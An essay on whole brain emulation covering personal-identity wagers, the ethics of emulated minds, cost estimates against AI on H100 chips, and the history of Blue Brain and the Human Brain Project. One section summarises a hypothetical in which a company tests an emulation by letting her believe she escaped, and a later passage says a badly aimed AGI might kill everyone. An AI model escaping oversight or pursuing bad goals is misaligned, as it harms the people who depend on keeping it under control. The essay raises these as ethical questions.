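Agar thinks the gain would be small. He expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", when new therapies add years of life faster than the years pass, before anyone can upload. A candidate for uploading might then be healthy, with centuries ahead of her. He also argues that large gains are worth less to us than their size suggests. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. And a vastly enhanced mind might stop caring about the people it used to love, and few parents would choose that.

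Levy's *Searle's Wager* (2011) replied to an earlier version of Agar's argument, in which any probability of death above zero was enough to reject uploading. Levy objected that too many ordinary actions might kill us for that rule to guide anyone. He also thinks that uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes. According to John Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters, and defended his estimate by appealing to modesty, the idea that you should take seriously the possibility that equally well-informed people who disagree with you about such a question are right.

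With that concession, the wager gives a healthy person a good reason to refuse a destructive scan, but gives little reason to someone who is about to die. Suppose Irena has six months to live and could have 25 years as an emulation, each as good as a biological year. Then *U* is 50 times *B*, and uploading is the better bet if its chance of working is above 2 percent. Agar allows an exception for the terminally ill. If the team scans Irena only after she has died, she has no biological life left to lose.

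If the aim of emulation is to save lives, identical copies of one person may count for less than emulations of different people. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill, and whose brain a team scans just before she dies. The team can run the rest of her life *N* times, each time in a sealed simulated world where exactly the same things happen, or it can run *N* different patients once each. If every life has value *V*, both plans are worth *N* × *V*, and repeating Alice is cheaper because it takes only one scan. Kent finds this hard to accept. He thinks the repeats may add nothing, and his intuition remains that they are at least worth less than new people would be. If so, running the same life a thousand times would not count as saving a thousand lives, and a team that wanted to save lives should scan many people instead of copying one. His argument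 doesn't apply to copies that go on to live quite different lives.

### Experiments on a model brain

Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, became interested in emulation through AI safety. In his 2026 essay for Asimov Press, he recalls hoping that AI models whose thought and behaviour came directly from human brains would act more in line with human values. He is now "less certain" of this, given how fast AI is developing, and thinks other uses of emulation may be even more valuable.

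Most of those uses are scientific. A small example is the model of the fruit fly's brain that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024. It includes all 140,000 neurons and the wiring that other scientists had mapped. The researchers sent simulated sugar signals to the taste neurons and followed the activity through the network. That activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But the researchers had silenced most of the brain to keep it from interfering with feeding, and the model could not reproduce flight, learning or song.

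The Allen Institute expects that a working model of a human brain would let scientists run many virtual experiments without depending on real brain tissue, which is expensive and hard to get. It hopes the model will help them better understand Alzheimer's disease, ALS (which destroys the nerve cells that control movement), addiction and psychiatric disorders. Researchers could also use it to test whether new drugs work and are safe.

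How much of this a model could do depends on what its builders include. A model with the right receptors might show how blocking one of them changes the brain's activity. It could not show how Alzheimer's disease begins unless it also included the proteins that build up and the cells that die over many years. A model of the brain alone also could not show that a drug damages the liver. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute cautioned in GeekWire that a brain model running on a supercomputer is not necessarily complete or accurate. An imperfect model could still help researchers decide which experiments to run on real tissue. Schons makes a similarly modest claim for mental health research, that some experiments could be done digitally first.

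An AGI might find cures without emulating anyone, but it would still need something to experiment on. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* describes brain models as combining biological realism with experimental control, which no other tool does, including AI.

Medicine gives a good reason to build generic and partial brain models, but very little reason to copy individuals. Schons expects the first emulations to pool data from many brains and to have no particular person's memories or personality, which may be enough for a researcher studying addiction. A copy of one patient's brain might help a doctor choose that patient's treatment if the patient could survive the scan, but scanning is currently fatal.

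### What could happen to the emulation

A reader of Asimov Press asked whether an emulation faithful enough for useful experiments would also be a human mind that deserves the same protection as a biological one, and Schons shared the intuition that it would. Irena's and the neurologist's interests then conflict. Irena gains nothing from her emulation unless it is conscious, but the neurologist would prefer one that isn't, because she could then give it a stroke without hurting anybody.

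*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes how badly a project might treat an emulation. In its story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds "Emma" from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her first states are too disordered for beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she resembles someone dreaming or in psychosis, and it takes about another million to make her coherent. The company then tests whether her goals are safe. It lets her think she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her brain until she behaves. It puts her through bereavement and betrayal to see whether her goals survive them. It also resets her often, because she works best when she believes she has just come back from holiday.

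Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in Emma's case: creating her, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her and denying her any political say. They argue that ordinary safety measures could easily involve each of these wrongs, and that removing one is difficult without adding another, though they don't predict that a typical emulation would undergo all ten. Keeping back-ups of Emma, for instance, may avoid destroying her but means creating more of her. Giving her pleasure afterwards would not cancel the wrongs, and would do nothing for earlier versions that the company had already deleted. The company also can't rely on her consent, because it shaped her mind and has to deceive her for the tests to work.

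The problem remains even if we doubt that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to give at least a 50 percent chance that she is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that her interests are comparable to a person's. Her copies go through about 10 billion subjective years of testing before their general release. Even at 1 percent, that is an expected 100 million subjective years of testing on beings who matter as much as we do.

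Irena's position is better in one respect, because she can consent to the scan while she is alive. But if the pessimists about identity are right, she would be consenting for somebody else. She also could not know what a failed attempt would feel like. An error in the model might leave the copy confused or in pain, and the team might run many faulty versions before one could play the Schubert. Bradley and Saad mention a 2024 simulation of Parkinson's disease by researchers who remarked that virtual interventions, unlike those on patients, have no limits. That attitude would be dangerous in a laboratory with a working emulation of Irena.

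The danger continues after a successful scan. A LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* cites the writer Gwern's warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies for what would feel to them like ages. In Agar's wager, death is the worst outcome, but such torture would be far worse. So even someone who uploads after dying takes a risk, which depends partly on who keeps the file.

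These objections also apply to designed AI. Bradley and Saad make the same argument about advanced successors of today's systems. The less a system resembles a human, the less sure we can be that it has interests, but the harder it is to recognise what would harm it. With an emulation, we would at least know what harm to look for, and we would have much less excuse for ignoring it.

### AGI first, emulation afterwards

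Someone who wants emulation for any of these reasons might still prefer AGI to be built first. Goertzel (2007), writing about "cyber-immortality", suggested that if AI advanced quickly, artificial scientists could work out how to scan brains and build the computers to run the emulations. In an interview quoted in Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), he proposed creating a "benevolent" AGI and asking it to solve all of humanity's hardest problems, including death.

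Goertzel also proposed using AI minds to study identity. Researchers could move an AI to new hardware or double its intelligence, then ask whether it still felt like the same mind. If it did only after gradual changes, people would have a reason to upload themselves slowly. He noted that altering a conscious AI against its will would be wrong, though some might volunteer. The results would be hard to interpret, since Agar's doubt about the testimony of uploads applies equally to an AI's.

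Building AGI first might also spare emulations some mistreatment. Belkin (2026), in *Lena, or the road not taken*, observes that AI already does many of the jobs that companies in fiction enslave uploaded people to do, and expects that nobody will need simulated brains for their labour. That would remove one motive for abusing emulations, but they could still be harmed by cruelty or careless research.

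The plan works only if AGI greatly speeds up neuroscience. Schons is sceptical, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects emulation to take several years after AGI, not months. Even a short delay matters to people who are dying now. Chalmers suggests preserving their brains at low temperature, though nobody yet knows whether that keeps enough information. If it doesn't, a superintelligence might reconstruct someone from medical data, recordings, writings and the memories of friends. The result might come close to Irena, but the memory of the school recital would be lost.

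Reviving the dead through emulation also depends on somebody still wanting to do it. Chalmers points out that our successors may not care to bring back everyone who ever lived. An AGI that cured diseases and stopped ageing would leave fewer people with a reason to upload. That would suit living patients but not people who had already died.

Above all, Goertzel's plan depends on the AGI being benevolent. An AGI with bad goals, or one controlled by people with other priorities, might never do the neuroscience, and it might kill everyone. Anyone who thinks that developing emulations first would make these outcomes less likely has a reason to prefer that order, even if AGI would make emulation much easier.

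## Whether emulated people could compete with AI on cost

The thousand copies of Tomasz Wilk ran on free hardware. In practice, somebody would have to pay for the computers, and would do so only if the copies' work was worth more than the computers cost. Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that emulated workers' labor could be worth that much, and that they would then take over most jobs.

### Copying a lawyer

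Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. If somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which requires wages that cover its living costs, including the computer that runs it. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and it can even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

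Suppose that contract lawyers earn $100 an hour and that a copy of an emulated lawyer can live on $10 an hour. Copies are worth making at $100, and remain so as competition from earlier copies pushes the wage down to $50 and then $20. Copying stops only when the wage gets close to $10. Most emulated lawyers might refuse to make copies of themselves to live like that, but a few who agreed could fill the whole market.

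Wages would fall while total wealth rose. The number of biological workers grows slowly however much investors spend, but the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories built computers to run them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson suggests that the world economy might double every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would be about 8,000 times as large after a year. People who lived on their wages would struggle financially, though Hanson thinks that those who owned shares in the firms lending to emulations could stop working and still get richer.

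A critique at Econlib (2016) accepts Hanson's premise about the technology but argues that his reasoning from it isn't rigorous. His wage argument is stronger than his growth forecast because it requires only a few willing workers and some lenders who want a return. The growth forecast also requires mines, factories and power stations to expand at the forecast pace.

Both depend on emulations arriving before comparable AI. Hanson says so in 1994, under the heading "If A.I. Is Hard", and he expects the era of emulations to end once human-level AI runs on hardware of competitive cost. He had reason to expect a long wait, because, as he described in a talk about the book, he had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate,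 the whole distance would take two to four centuries, but AI has since advanced far faster.

Jacob Cannell turned Hanson's condition into a test in a talk at Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*. If people want emulations as workers, he argued, the total cost of an emulation must be no higher than the cost of AGI. He compared the cost of imaging a brain with that of training an AI. Both are one-time costs that the owner can spread over every copy, so even a scan costing billions of dollars might pay for itself. But the cost of running an emulation recurs with every copy and every hour.

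### Fitting Irena into memory

The most detailed estimate of that running cost is in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which a writer using the name djbinder posted on LessWrong on 28 April 2026. Its calculations build on the neuron and synapse models in the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. The author used the AI model Claude extensively for both the estimates and the writing, credits it with the appendices, and calls the appendix estimates rough.

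Irena's brain would have about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. In the model that djbinder chose, each neuron has five electrically distinct parts, and each synapse becomes briefly stronger or weaker with use. Updating everything 10,000 times a second takes 1.4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations per second, 98 percent of them for the synapses. An H100, the Nvidia chip used as the unit in these estimates, can do 6.7 × 10^13 of these operations per second. Its fastest circuits multiply the dense grids of numbers found in AI models, and brain models cannot use them. The arithmetic alone would need about 209,000 H100s. Fetching the data for every synapse 10,000 times a second would raise the number to between 400,000 and a million.

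Nearly all of this computation is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average and nothing happens at a synapse in more than 99.9 percent of the updates. A program can instead update each synapse only when a signal reaches it, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the last signal. djbinder estimates that this event-driven method would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and that storing numbers less precisely would double the speed again. The arithmetic would then need only about 5,000 chips, even with an allowance for long-term learning.

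The memory requirement shrinks much less, because even an idle synapse has a strength, a pair of neurons it connects and a record of its recent activity. The machine has to keep all of this data immediately accessible for when a signal arrives. Including the extra data that would let Irena learn, her synapses take up about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so she needs roughly 40,000 of them, eight times as many as the arithmetic requires.

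The central estimate is nevertheless 20,000 chips, because it assumes that the team can delete Irena's weakest synapses. The table uses djbinder's rounded figures and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Pruning | Memory | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate (central estimate) | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Aggressive | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

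The team would have to delete more than two fifths of Irena's synapses to get from 3.5 petabytes to 2. djbinder acknowledges that nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such pruning, and her memory of the school recital might depend partly on weak synapses. The data used for learning may also need full precision, which would raise the unpruned total to about 4.5 petabytes and require about 56,000 chips. For a faithful copy, $80,000 an hour is a better starting point than $40,000.

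The true figure could be much higher. The model leaves out glial cells and the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that full realism might take hundreds of parts per neuron. The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ran from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on the level of detail, and researchers still don't know which level is enough.

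### Why the speed stops near five times

Irena needs the same amount of memory at any speed, and at human speed most of her chips' arithmetic capacity would go unused. Running her faster therefore makes each hour of her own time cheaper. At five times human speed, she gets five hours of piano practice from each hour of chip rental.

The simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and no chip can begin the next step until all the chips have finished the current one and exchanged signals. At *N* times human speed, each step must therefore finish within 100/*N* microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, the limit is 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for the synapses and communication. At ten times, the limit is 10 microseconds, which isn't enough to update the neurons.

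Adding chips would speed up the emulation, because each chip would simulate fewer neurons. But running Irena twice as fast on twice as many chips would cost the same for each hour she experiences. At 100 times human speed, each step of the simulation would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return, so adding more chips could not make her run any faster.

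Even five times human speed may be too hopeful. The figures in djbinder's appendix imply that Irena's synapses would generate about 11 petabytes of memory traffic per second at human speed, and about 55 at five times that speed. Twenty thousand H100s can move at most 60 petabytes per second, and djbinder expects scattered requests like these to achieve only 10 to 30 percent of that. Moderate pruning would reduce the traffic, but not by enough. The much simpler Fudan University simulation ran so slowly that simulating one hour of brain activity would cost about $3.4 million at $2 an hour per processor.

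### The price of an hour's work

If a machine costs $40,000 an hour and runs Irena at one to five times human speed, an hour of her work costs $8,000 to $40,000. Djbinder estimates that a senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation is 40 to 200 times as expensive. At that price, nobody would copy Hanson's lawyer to draft contracts, even in a world without AI. The economy Hanson describes therefore requires cheap hardware as well as slow progress in AI.

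A thousand copies of Wilk at five times human speed would need 20 million chips, half of the AI computing power that djbinder projects for the whole world at the end of 2026. Renting them would cost about $350 billion a year, for 5,000 person-years of number theory. The price also matters to people who want emulation for its own sake. Keeping Irena alive at human speed would cost about $350 million a year, which her family could afford only if they were very rich or prices fell a great deal.

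Irena's 20,000 chips could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, if each copy takes 8 to 16 chips. If each copy of the leading models of 2028 to 2030 needs 100 chips, the number drops to 200. An employer would choose Irena over all those copies only for work they couldn't do.

Djbinder also compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word memo. The memo costs a few cents with an AI model, while the emulation needs several hours at $40,000 an hour, which makes it about a million times as expensive. This comparison understates the AI's cost because it counts only the words in the finished memo, and a model may produce many more while working out what to write. But even if it produced a hundred times as many, the emulation would still cost about ten thousand times as much.

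All these comparisons assume that AI can do the job. If no AI could do number theory as well as Wilk, AI's low price would be irrelevant. Djbinder responds that emulation won't be developed without AGI's help, and that to transform the economy, AGI must do mental work at a cost not far above human wages. On this view, cheap AI competition would already exist by the time anyone could hire an emulated Wilk. Hanson assumed that emulation would come first, but he and Djbinder agree about what cheap AI would do to the market for emulated workers.

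### Cheaper chips and simpler neurons

Computing that costs $40,000 an hour today will eventually cost much less, but the price may fall more slowly than people expect because memory has improved less than processing power. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, today's El Capitan supercomputer has about 42,400 times the processing power of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer from 2004, but only 540 times the memory. Cheaper chips also make AI cheaper, so they could let emulations undercut biological workers without narrowing the cost gap with AI.

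Specialized hardware might save more. Emulating Irena fills an H100's memory long before it uses all the chip's processing power. A machine with more memory per processor would avoid that waste. But running her at five times human speed also uses the idle processing power, so the two savings partly overlap.

Neuromorphic chips are designed to be event-driven, like the brain. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Irena would need 75 of these machines for her neurons and more than 1,300 for her synapses. At the workshop, Michael Andregg of the computing company Fathom Radiant was more hopeful. According to Foresight Institute, he expected the computing requirements to fall within five to ten years and thought the task might be easier than people assume if a model of the brain's circuits is detailed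 enough.

Simpler neuron models could also reduce the cost. A model that treats each neuron as a single point needs about a hundredth of the arithmetic of one that represents its branches. This would hardly change the number of H100s needed, because the synapses would still fill their memory, but it could make a large difference on memory-rich hardware. By djbinder's figures for the synapses, the remaining arithmetic would take perhaps 400 to 800 H100s, or $800 to $1,600 an hour, plus the cost of the memory. That begins to approach the pay of an expensive specialist. But real neurons may do some of their calculation in their branches, and nobody knows whether Irena could manage without it.

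### Distilling a person

The most radical way to cut the cost is distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the full emulation does. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, the network could learn from the signals that pass through each one, and training might be quick and fairly cheap. If engineers can use only the emulated person's outward behaviour, they get far less information from each hour of running the emulation.

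djbinder guesses that a network could learn to predict her next few seconds at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident about how her thoughts, memories and beliefs would develop over months or years. To learn that, the network might need examples from equally long runs of the full emulation. At $8,000 to $40,000 an hour, a year of Irena's time costs between $70 million and $350 million. An employer who wanted a million copies could afford this, because it comes to at most $350 per copy. But Irena would have to live through every year of the training data, perhaps in many versions, and most of those versions might have no life afterwards.

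The distilled network might also only simulate Irena, since it need not follow the same internal process. An employer wouldn't mind if the work was good, but Irena might not survive as that network.

Nobody knows how small such a network could be. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives a central estimate of 10^15 operations per second for matching what the brain can do. Hanson similarly assumed in 1994 that a brain model would need 10^15 instructions per second. The emulation in djbinder's estimate needs between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, 300 to 1,000 times Carlsmith's figure.

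Whether emulations could ever compete with biological workers depends largely on that gap. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second on its fastest circuits, which AI models use. If a distilled Wilk needed no more than that, his arithmetic would cost $2 an hour, a hundredth of what the knowledge worker costs. If he couldn't use those circuits, it would cost about $30 an hour, still much less than the worker.

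But Carlsmith estimated how much arithmetic would be enough to perform any mental task that a human brain can perform, not how much it would take to copy a particular person. Open Philanthropy notes that such tasks also require memory and the capacity to move data. Carlsmith's figure is better evidence about what an efficient AI might need than about how far engineers could compress an emulation of Irena. If it is right, AI developers can aim for the same low cost without scanning anybody. If it is too low, the comparison with today's AI is unaffected, because current models run on 8 to 16 chips.

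A faithful network would also have the brain's inefficiencies. Evolution was limited to the chemistry of living cells, and much of Wilk's brain does things his proofs don't need, such as controlling his balance. Engineers could remove those parts and then replace his slower ways of reasoning with better ones, but each change would make him more like a designed AI. Djbinder concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete for ordinary mental work, and that any demand for them has to come from people who need a particular human. Such demand could exist even at the central estimate's price. A two-hour recital by the emulated Irena would cost $80,000 in chips, or $40 a seat in a 2,000-seat hall, not counting her practice time.

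## Whether copying a brain is a surer route than designing a mind

All these prices assume that an emulation would work. The neuroscientist Randal Koene said in 2011 that emulation was "virtually guaranteed to work, given sufficient resources". Koene founded Carboncopies, a non-profit for emulation research. According to *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of AI, he has been bringing together experts and projects in the field since 1994. The reason for such confidence is that we already know a physical object can produce general intelligence, because Irena's brain does. An engineer who designs an AI has no such assurance, since the design may lack something essential. A team that copies a brain doesn't need to know what is essential, as long as the copy includes it.

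Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), was at least as confident. In 2009 he expected brain models to supplant AI, and Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes him saying of a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years".

Koene's guarantee depends on having sufficient resources, and the existence of brains doesn't show how much is sufficient. The Sun proves that fusion releases energy, but engineers have spent more than seventy years trying to build a fusion power station. The existence of brains is also just as encouraging to designers, since it shows that intelligence needs only ordinary matter. Copying is the surer route only if a team can do it without first solving the problems that designers face, above all understanding how intelligence works.

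### Birds and aeroplanes

Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought in 2009 that AGI did not require replicating the brain. People who agree with him often point to aeroplanes, whose wings have no feathers and don't fold in the middle or flap as a bird's do. Engineers would have taken much longer to achieve flight if they had insisted on copying birds.

Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to make things complex, mysterious and efficient even when a simple, wasteful design would suit people just as well. So we would expect the brain to be hard to understand whether or not there is an easier way to build a mind.

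*Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* notes that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, helped develop simple models of lift to explain how they fly, tested the models in wind tunnels and built new gliders from what they had learned. They copied a principle of bird flight without copying the whole bird. Their example is a good argument against emulating a brain to get AGI, but not against learning from brains.

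It was also easy to tell whether a flying machine flew. No single test like that exists for AGI, so a designer could leave out an ability that nobody thought to check. And the comparison assumes that people want flight, but Irena's family is more like someone who has lost a much-loved parrot and doesn't want an aeroplane.

### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom think a team could copy a brain with only a "small" amount of functional understanding. Similarly, anyone can copy a program to another computer and run it without knowing how the program works. But the copy runs because engineers know exactly what the processor does with each instruction, and an emulation team would need similar knowledge of neurons.

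Robin Hanson has argued that such knowledge is within reach. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with him, quotes the argument in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Hanson reasons that the brain's main function is to process signals and that evolution made it robust, so the physical quantities that carry signals should be fairly isolated from everything else in a cell. A team could measure those quantities and ignore the rest. Engineers have already done something similar with artificial ears and eyes. If progress continues at its recent rate, Hanson expects that within a thousand years at most, people will understand in great detail how single brain cells handle signals. His estimate supports the claim that emulation is possible but gives little indication of when it might be achieved.

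Byrnes doubts that the signals are so isolated. One of his examples is how a mother's brain triggers the release of milk. While her young suckle, certain neurons release the hormone oxytocin together in a pulse every few minutes. Researchers took decades to explain how these neurons synchronize, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. A model published in 2008 reproduced the pulses. In it, the neurons release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks usually describe as a neuron's inputs. A designer who only needed a machine to release oxytocin in pulses could have used a timer instead of reproducing this mechanism.

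In another of his examples, people and animals come to dislike a new food if they feel sick a few hours after trying it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. In neurons that respond to taste, researchers found two molecular processes that start 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, one ending after three hours and the other after eight. A laboratory that measured these neurons' responses over a few seconds would miss both. The emulated Irena could live without food aversions, but Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes make it easier to recall an idea we had three hours ago than one we last had yesterday, and she would need those processes to learn a sonata.

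Neurons can also store information by changing which of their genes are active, and a map of the wiring would not show these changes. Byrnes thinks this kind of storage probably matters too much to leave out, though he doesn't think it is the main way people learn.

No one can yet say which biological details a brain emulation can leave out. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter* (2019), De Schutter, a neuroscientist, said that researchers could not set any limit on the biological detail that might matter to what the brain can do. He added that many of the usual simplifications were more a matter of custom and had no solid scientific basis. This is a serious problem because a team cannot afford a computer that could run an emulation with every detail. To leave some out, it has to know which details the brain's abilities depend on.

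### What to do when the model fails

The first version of any large model is likely to be wrong somewhere. Dileep George, who co-founded two companies that took ideas for AI from the brain, thinks that copying a brain without a theory would fail for this reason. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dileep George*, he argues that if a giant brain simulation doesn't behave as expected, its builders can add more detail, but they can't debug it without a theory of what each part contributes.

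George grants that models of single neurons are very good. He compares a neuron model that is 99 percent right to an accurate model of a transistor. If engineers had such a transistor model but didn't know how a microprocessor works, they would be very unlikely to get a working one by connecting millions of transistors based on guesses from experiments. They would also need to understand logic, how gates carry it out, and how transistors make up gates.

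The analogy is a little unfair to emulation, because Sandberg and Bostrom's team would trace the connections in an actual brain rather than guess them. A perfect copy of every connection in a working chip would work, even if the people who copied it knew nothing about logic. But an imperfect copy might do nothing, and they would not know where to look for the fault.

Koene has come to a similar view. He said in a 2021 podcast interview that he might once have put more emphasis on not needing to know everything about the brain, and that this was a bit naive. That view depends on the team collecting the right data, converting them correctly into the numbers the model needs, and having the right model, and each of these needs testing. Before a team can ask whether its model of a hippocampus (a region important for memory) matches Irena's, it has to check that the model works like a human hippocampus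 at all, which requires knowing a good deal about how one works. Koene still holds that the team need not understand everything about Irena, because if it understands human brains in general, her scan can supply what makes hers different.

Recordings might replace some of the understanding needed to emulate a brain. A team could record the signals that enter and leave a piece of living brain, feed the same inputs to a model of that piece and compare the outputs. But no model will match a living brain spike for spike, so the team has to choose which differences to accept. If it doesn't know how the signals carry information, it may accept a model that reproduces their general pattern but loses the information.

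Designers of AI also build things they don't fully understand, such as large language models. But training has a way to correct errors that copying lacks. At every step, the training program measures how far the network's output is from the target and adjusts the network to reduce the difference, so nobody has to know what each connection is for. Copying a brain from a scan provides no such measurement, and Byrnes points out that until the simulation behaves correctly, its builders have a bad model and don't know how to fix it.

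A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post suggests using training to make the copy. Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, record everything a mouse does, and train a neural network to control a simulated mouse body in the same way. They would then train a second network to predict the first network's settings from a scan of the mouse's brain. If that worked for many mice, a scan might be enough to make a working copy of a new one, strictly speaking without any neuroscience. The second network would have to learn from many animals that researchers had both recorded and scanned, which for people could mean following volunteers with cameras for years and scanning their brains when they die. Even then, the network would have to learn where in a brain to find things the cameras never captured, such as a volunteer's memory of a school recital she never mentioned on camera.

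### Understanding the function instead

Even if building AGI requires some understanding of the brain, it may require much less than emulation does. Steven Byrnes makes this case in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). He argues that brains probably do some useful things in ways that nobody will be able to explain in practice, but that engineers can still find out what those things are and write their own programs to do them.

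For the first part, he describes a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a programmable chip. The resulting circuit had just 37 logic gates and did a job that seemed impossible with so few. It ran differently on chips that were supposed to be identical, some of its transistors did not act as simple on-off switches, and some parts seemed to influence others through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. Biological evolution had far more parts and time to work with than Thompson's experiment did.

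Byrnes's best example is a group of about thirty neurons that controls movements of the stomach in lobsters and other crustaceans. Researchers have had its complete connectome for decades. They have recorded from its cells and modelled them on computers, but they still cannot fully explain how it works. Yet its function is simple. It produces a rhythm, which an engineer can do with one line of code.

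Byrnes thinks that much of the brain is like this. A circuit that helps an animal survive does so by exploiting some regularity in the world, and people should be able to describe that regularity and write code that exploits it too. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than those of a microscopic worm's nervous system. We know what we are looking for in human intelligence, such as the ability to hold a conversation or invent something, whereas any detail of the worm's nervous system might be a side effect, or might help only in some situation that arises every five generations.

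He is most confident about the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform system for learning and prediction. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he locates many of our instincts. An instinct may be useful in 500 situations and harmful in 499, and there may be no simple reason for its exact form. A faithful copy of a person would have to include those instincts, whereas an AGI might work without them.

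The argument's weakness is that a rhythm is easier to describe than judgement or imagination. Even if a circuit's useful function always has a readable explanation, finding it may take a century. Byrnes thinks people already vaguely understand how the neocortex produces intelligence, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. By his account, they mean understanding every calculation and how cells carry it out. That is close to what an emulation team would need, and far more than a designer would.

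### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram has tested the copying approach on a larger scale than anyone else. His Blue Brain Project ran at EPFL from 2005 to the end of 2024. He told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in 2026 that the Swiss government gave him 330 million francs and a mandate to find "the recipe to build the brain". According to George, the team originally made very detailed models of neurons, connected them according to statistics from experiments, turned the simulation on and looked at what happened. George says large networks of simulated neurons easily produce oscillations. Researchers can then adjust the settings until the oscillations match a real brain's, but a match doesn't show that the model can do anything.

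Ben Goertzel was more impressed, but raised a related problem in his 2011 interview with Dambrot. Blue Brain had simulated a cortical column, a small cylinder of tissue from the neocortex. Ideally, the simulated column would respond to a given input with exactly the same output as a real one. The team had instead matched the statistical properties of a real column's inputs and outputs. Goertzel compared this to a simulation of his speech that matched the sound statistically but left out what he was saying. Nobody could tell whether the simulation contained the information in a real column, because how a column encodes information was unknown.

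Markram applied a strict standard to his rivals. In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's, and won a major computing prize for it. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technical officer calling the work a "hoax" and a "scam". Goertzel, who admired the simulation as a demonstration of hardware, explained that the network was about as large and as densely connected as a cat's brain but was wired at random.

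The Human Brain Project, which Markram founded, began in 2013 as one of the European Union's two flagship research programmes. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, he said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The grant proposal was more careful. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert review for the European Commission, quotes its aim as building shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, doubted that the project would have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

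In 2014, Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists, and eventually several hundred, signed a letter protesting the project's management and scientific direction. Outside experts recommended setting more precise goals and restoring the cognitive research. In February 2015, the board replaced the three-person committee with a larger one.

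The project had expected €1 billion and received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. By the time it ended in September 2023, it had produced more than 3,000 publications, detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, and EBRAINS, a set of shared data and tools that thousands of researchers use. It also developed simplified models of individual epilepsy patients' brains, and a French trial recruited 356 people to test whether such models could make surgery more successful. It did not simulate a whole human brain, and Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who took part, said he saw only "bits of the brain."

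Blue Brain got further with mice. The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* lists 70 million modelled neurons and 88 billion synapses, and the team published its methods in around 300 papers and 18 million lines of code. The project says in *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* that it can now reconstruct model mouse brains semi-automatically, using simplified models for the areas that scientists know less about. The results represent the average mouse and "are not exact digital twins of a specific brain". The algorithms it lists fill brain regions with cells, grow the cells' branches, connect the cells and run the simulation, but the list doesn't include a simulated mouse that finds food or learns its way around a maze.

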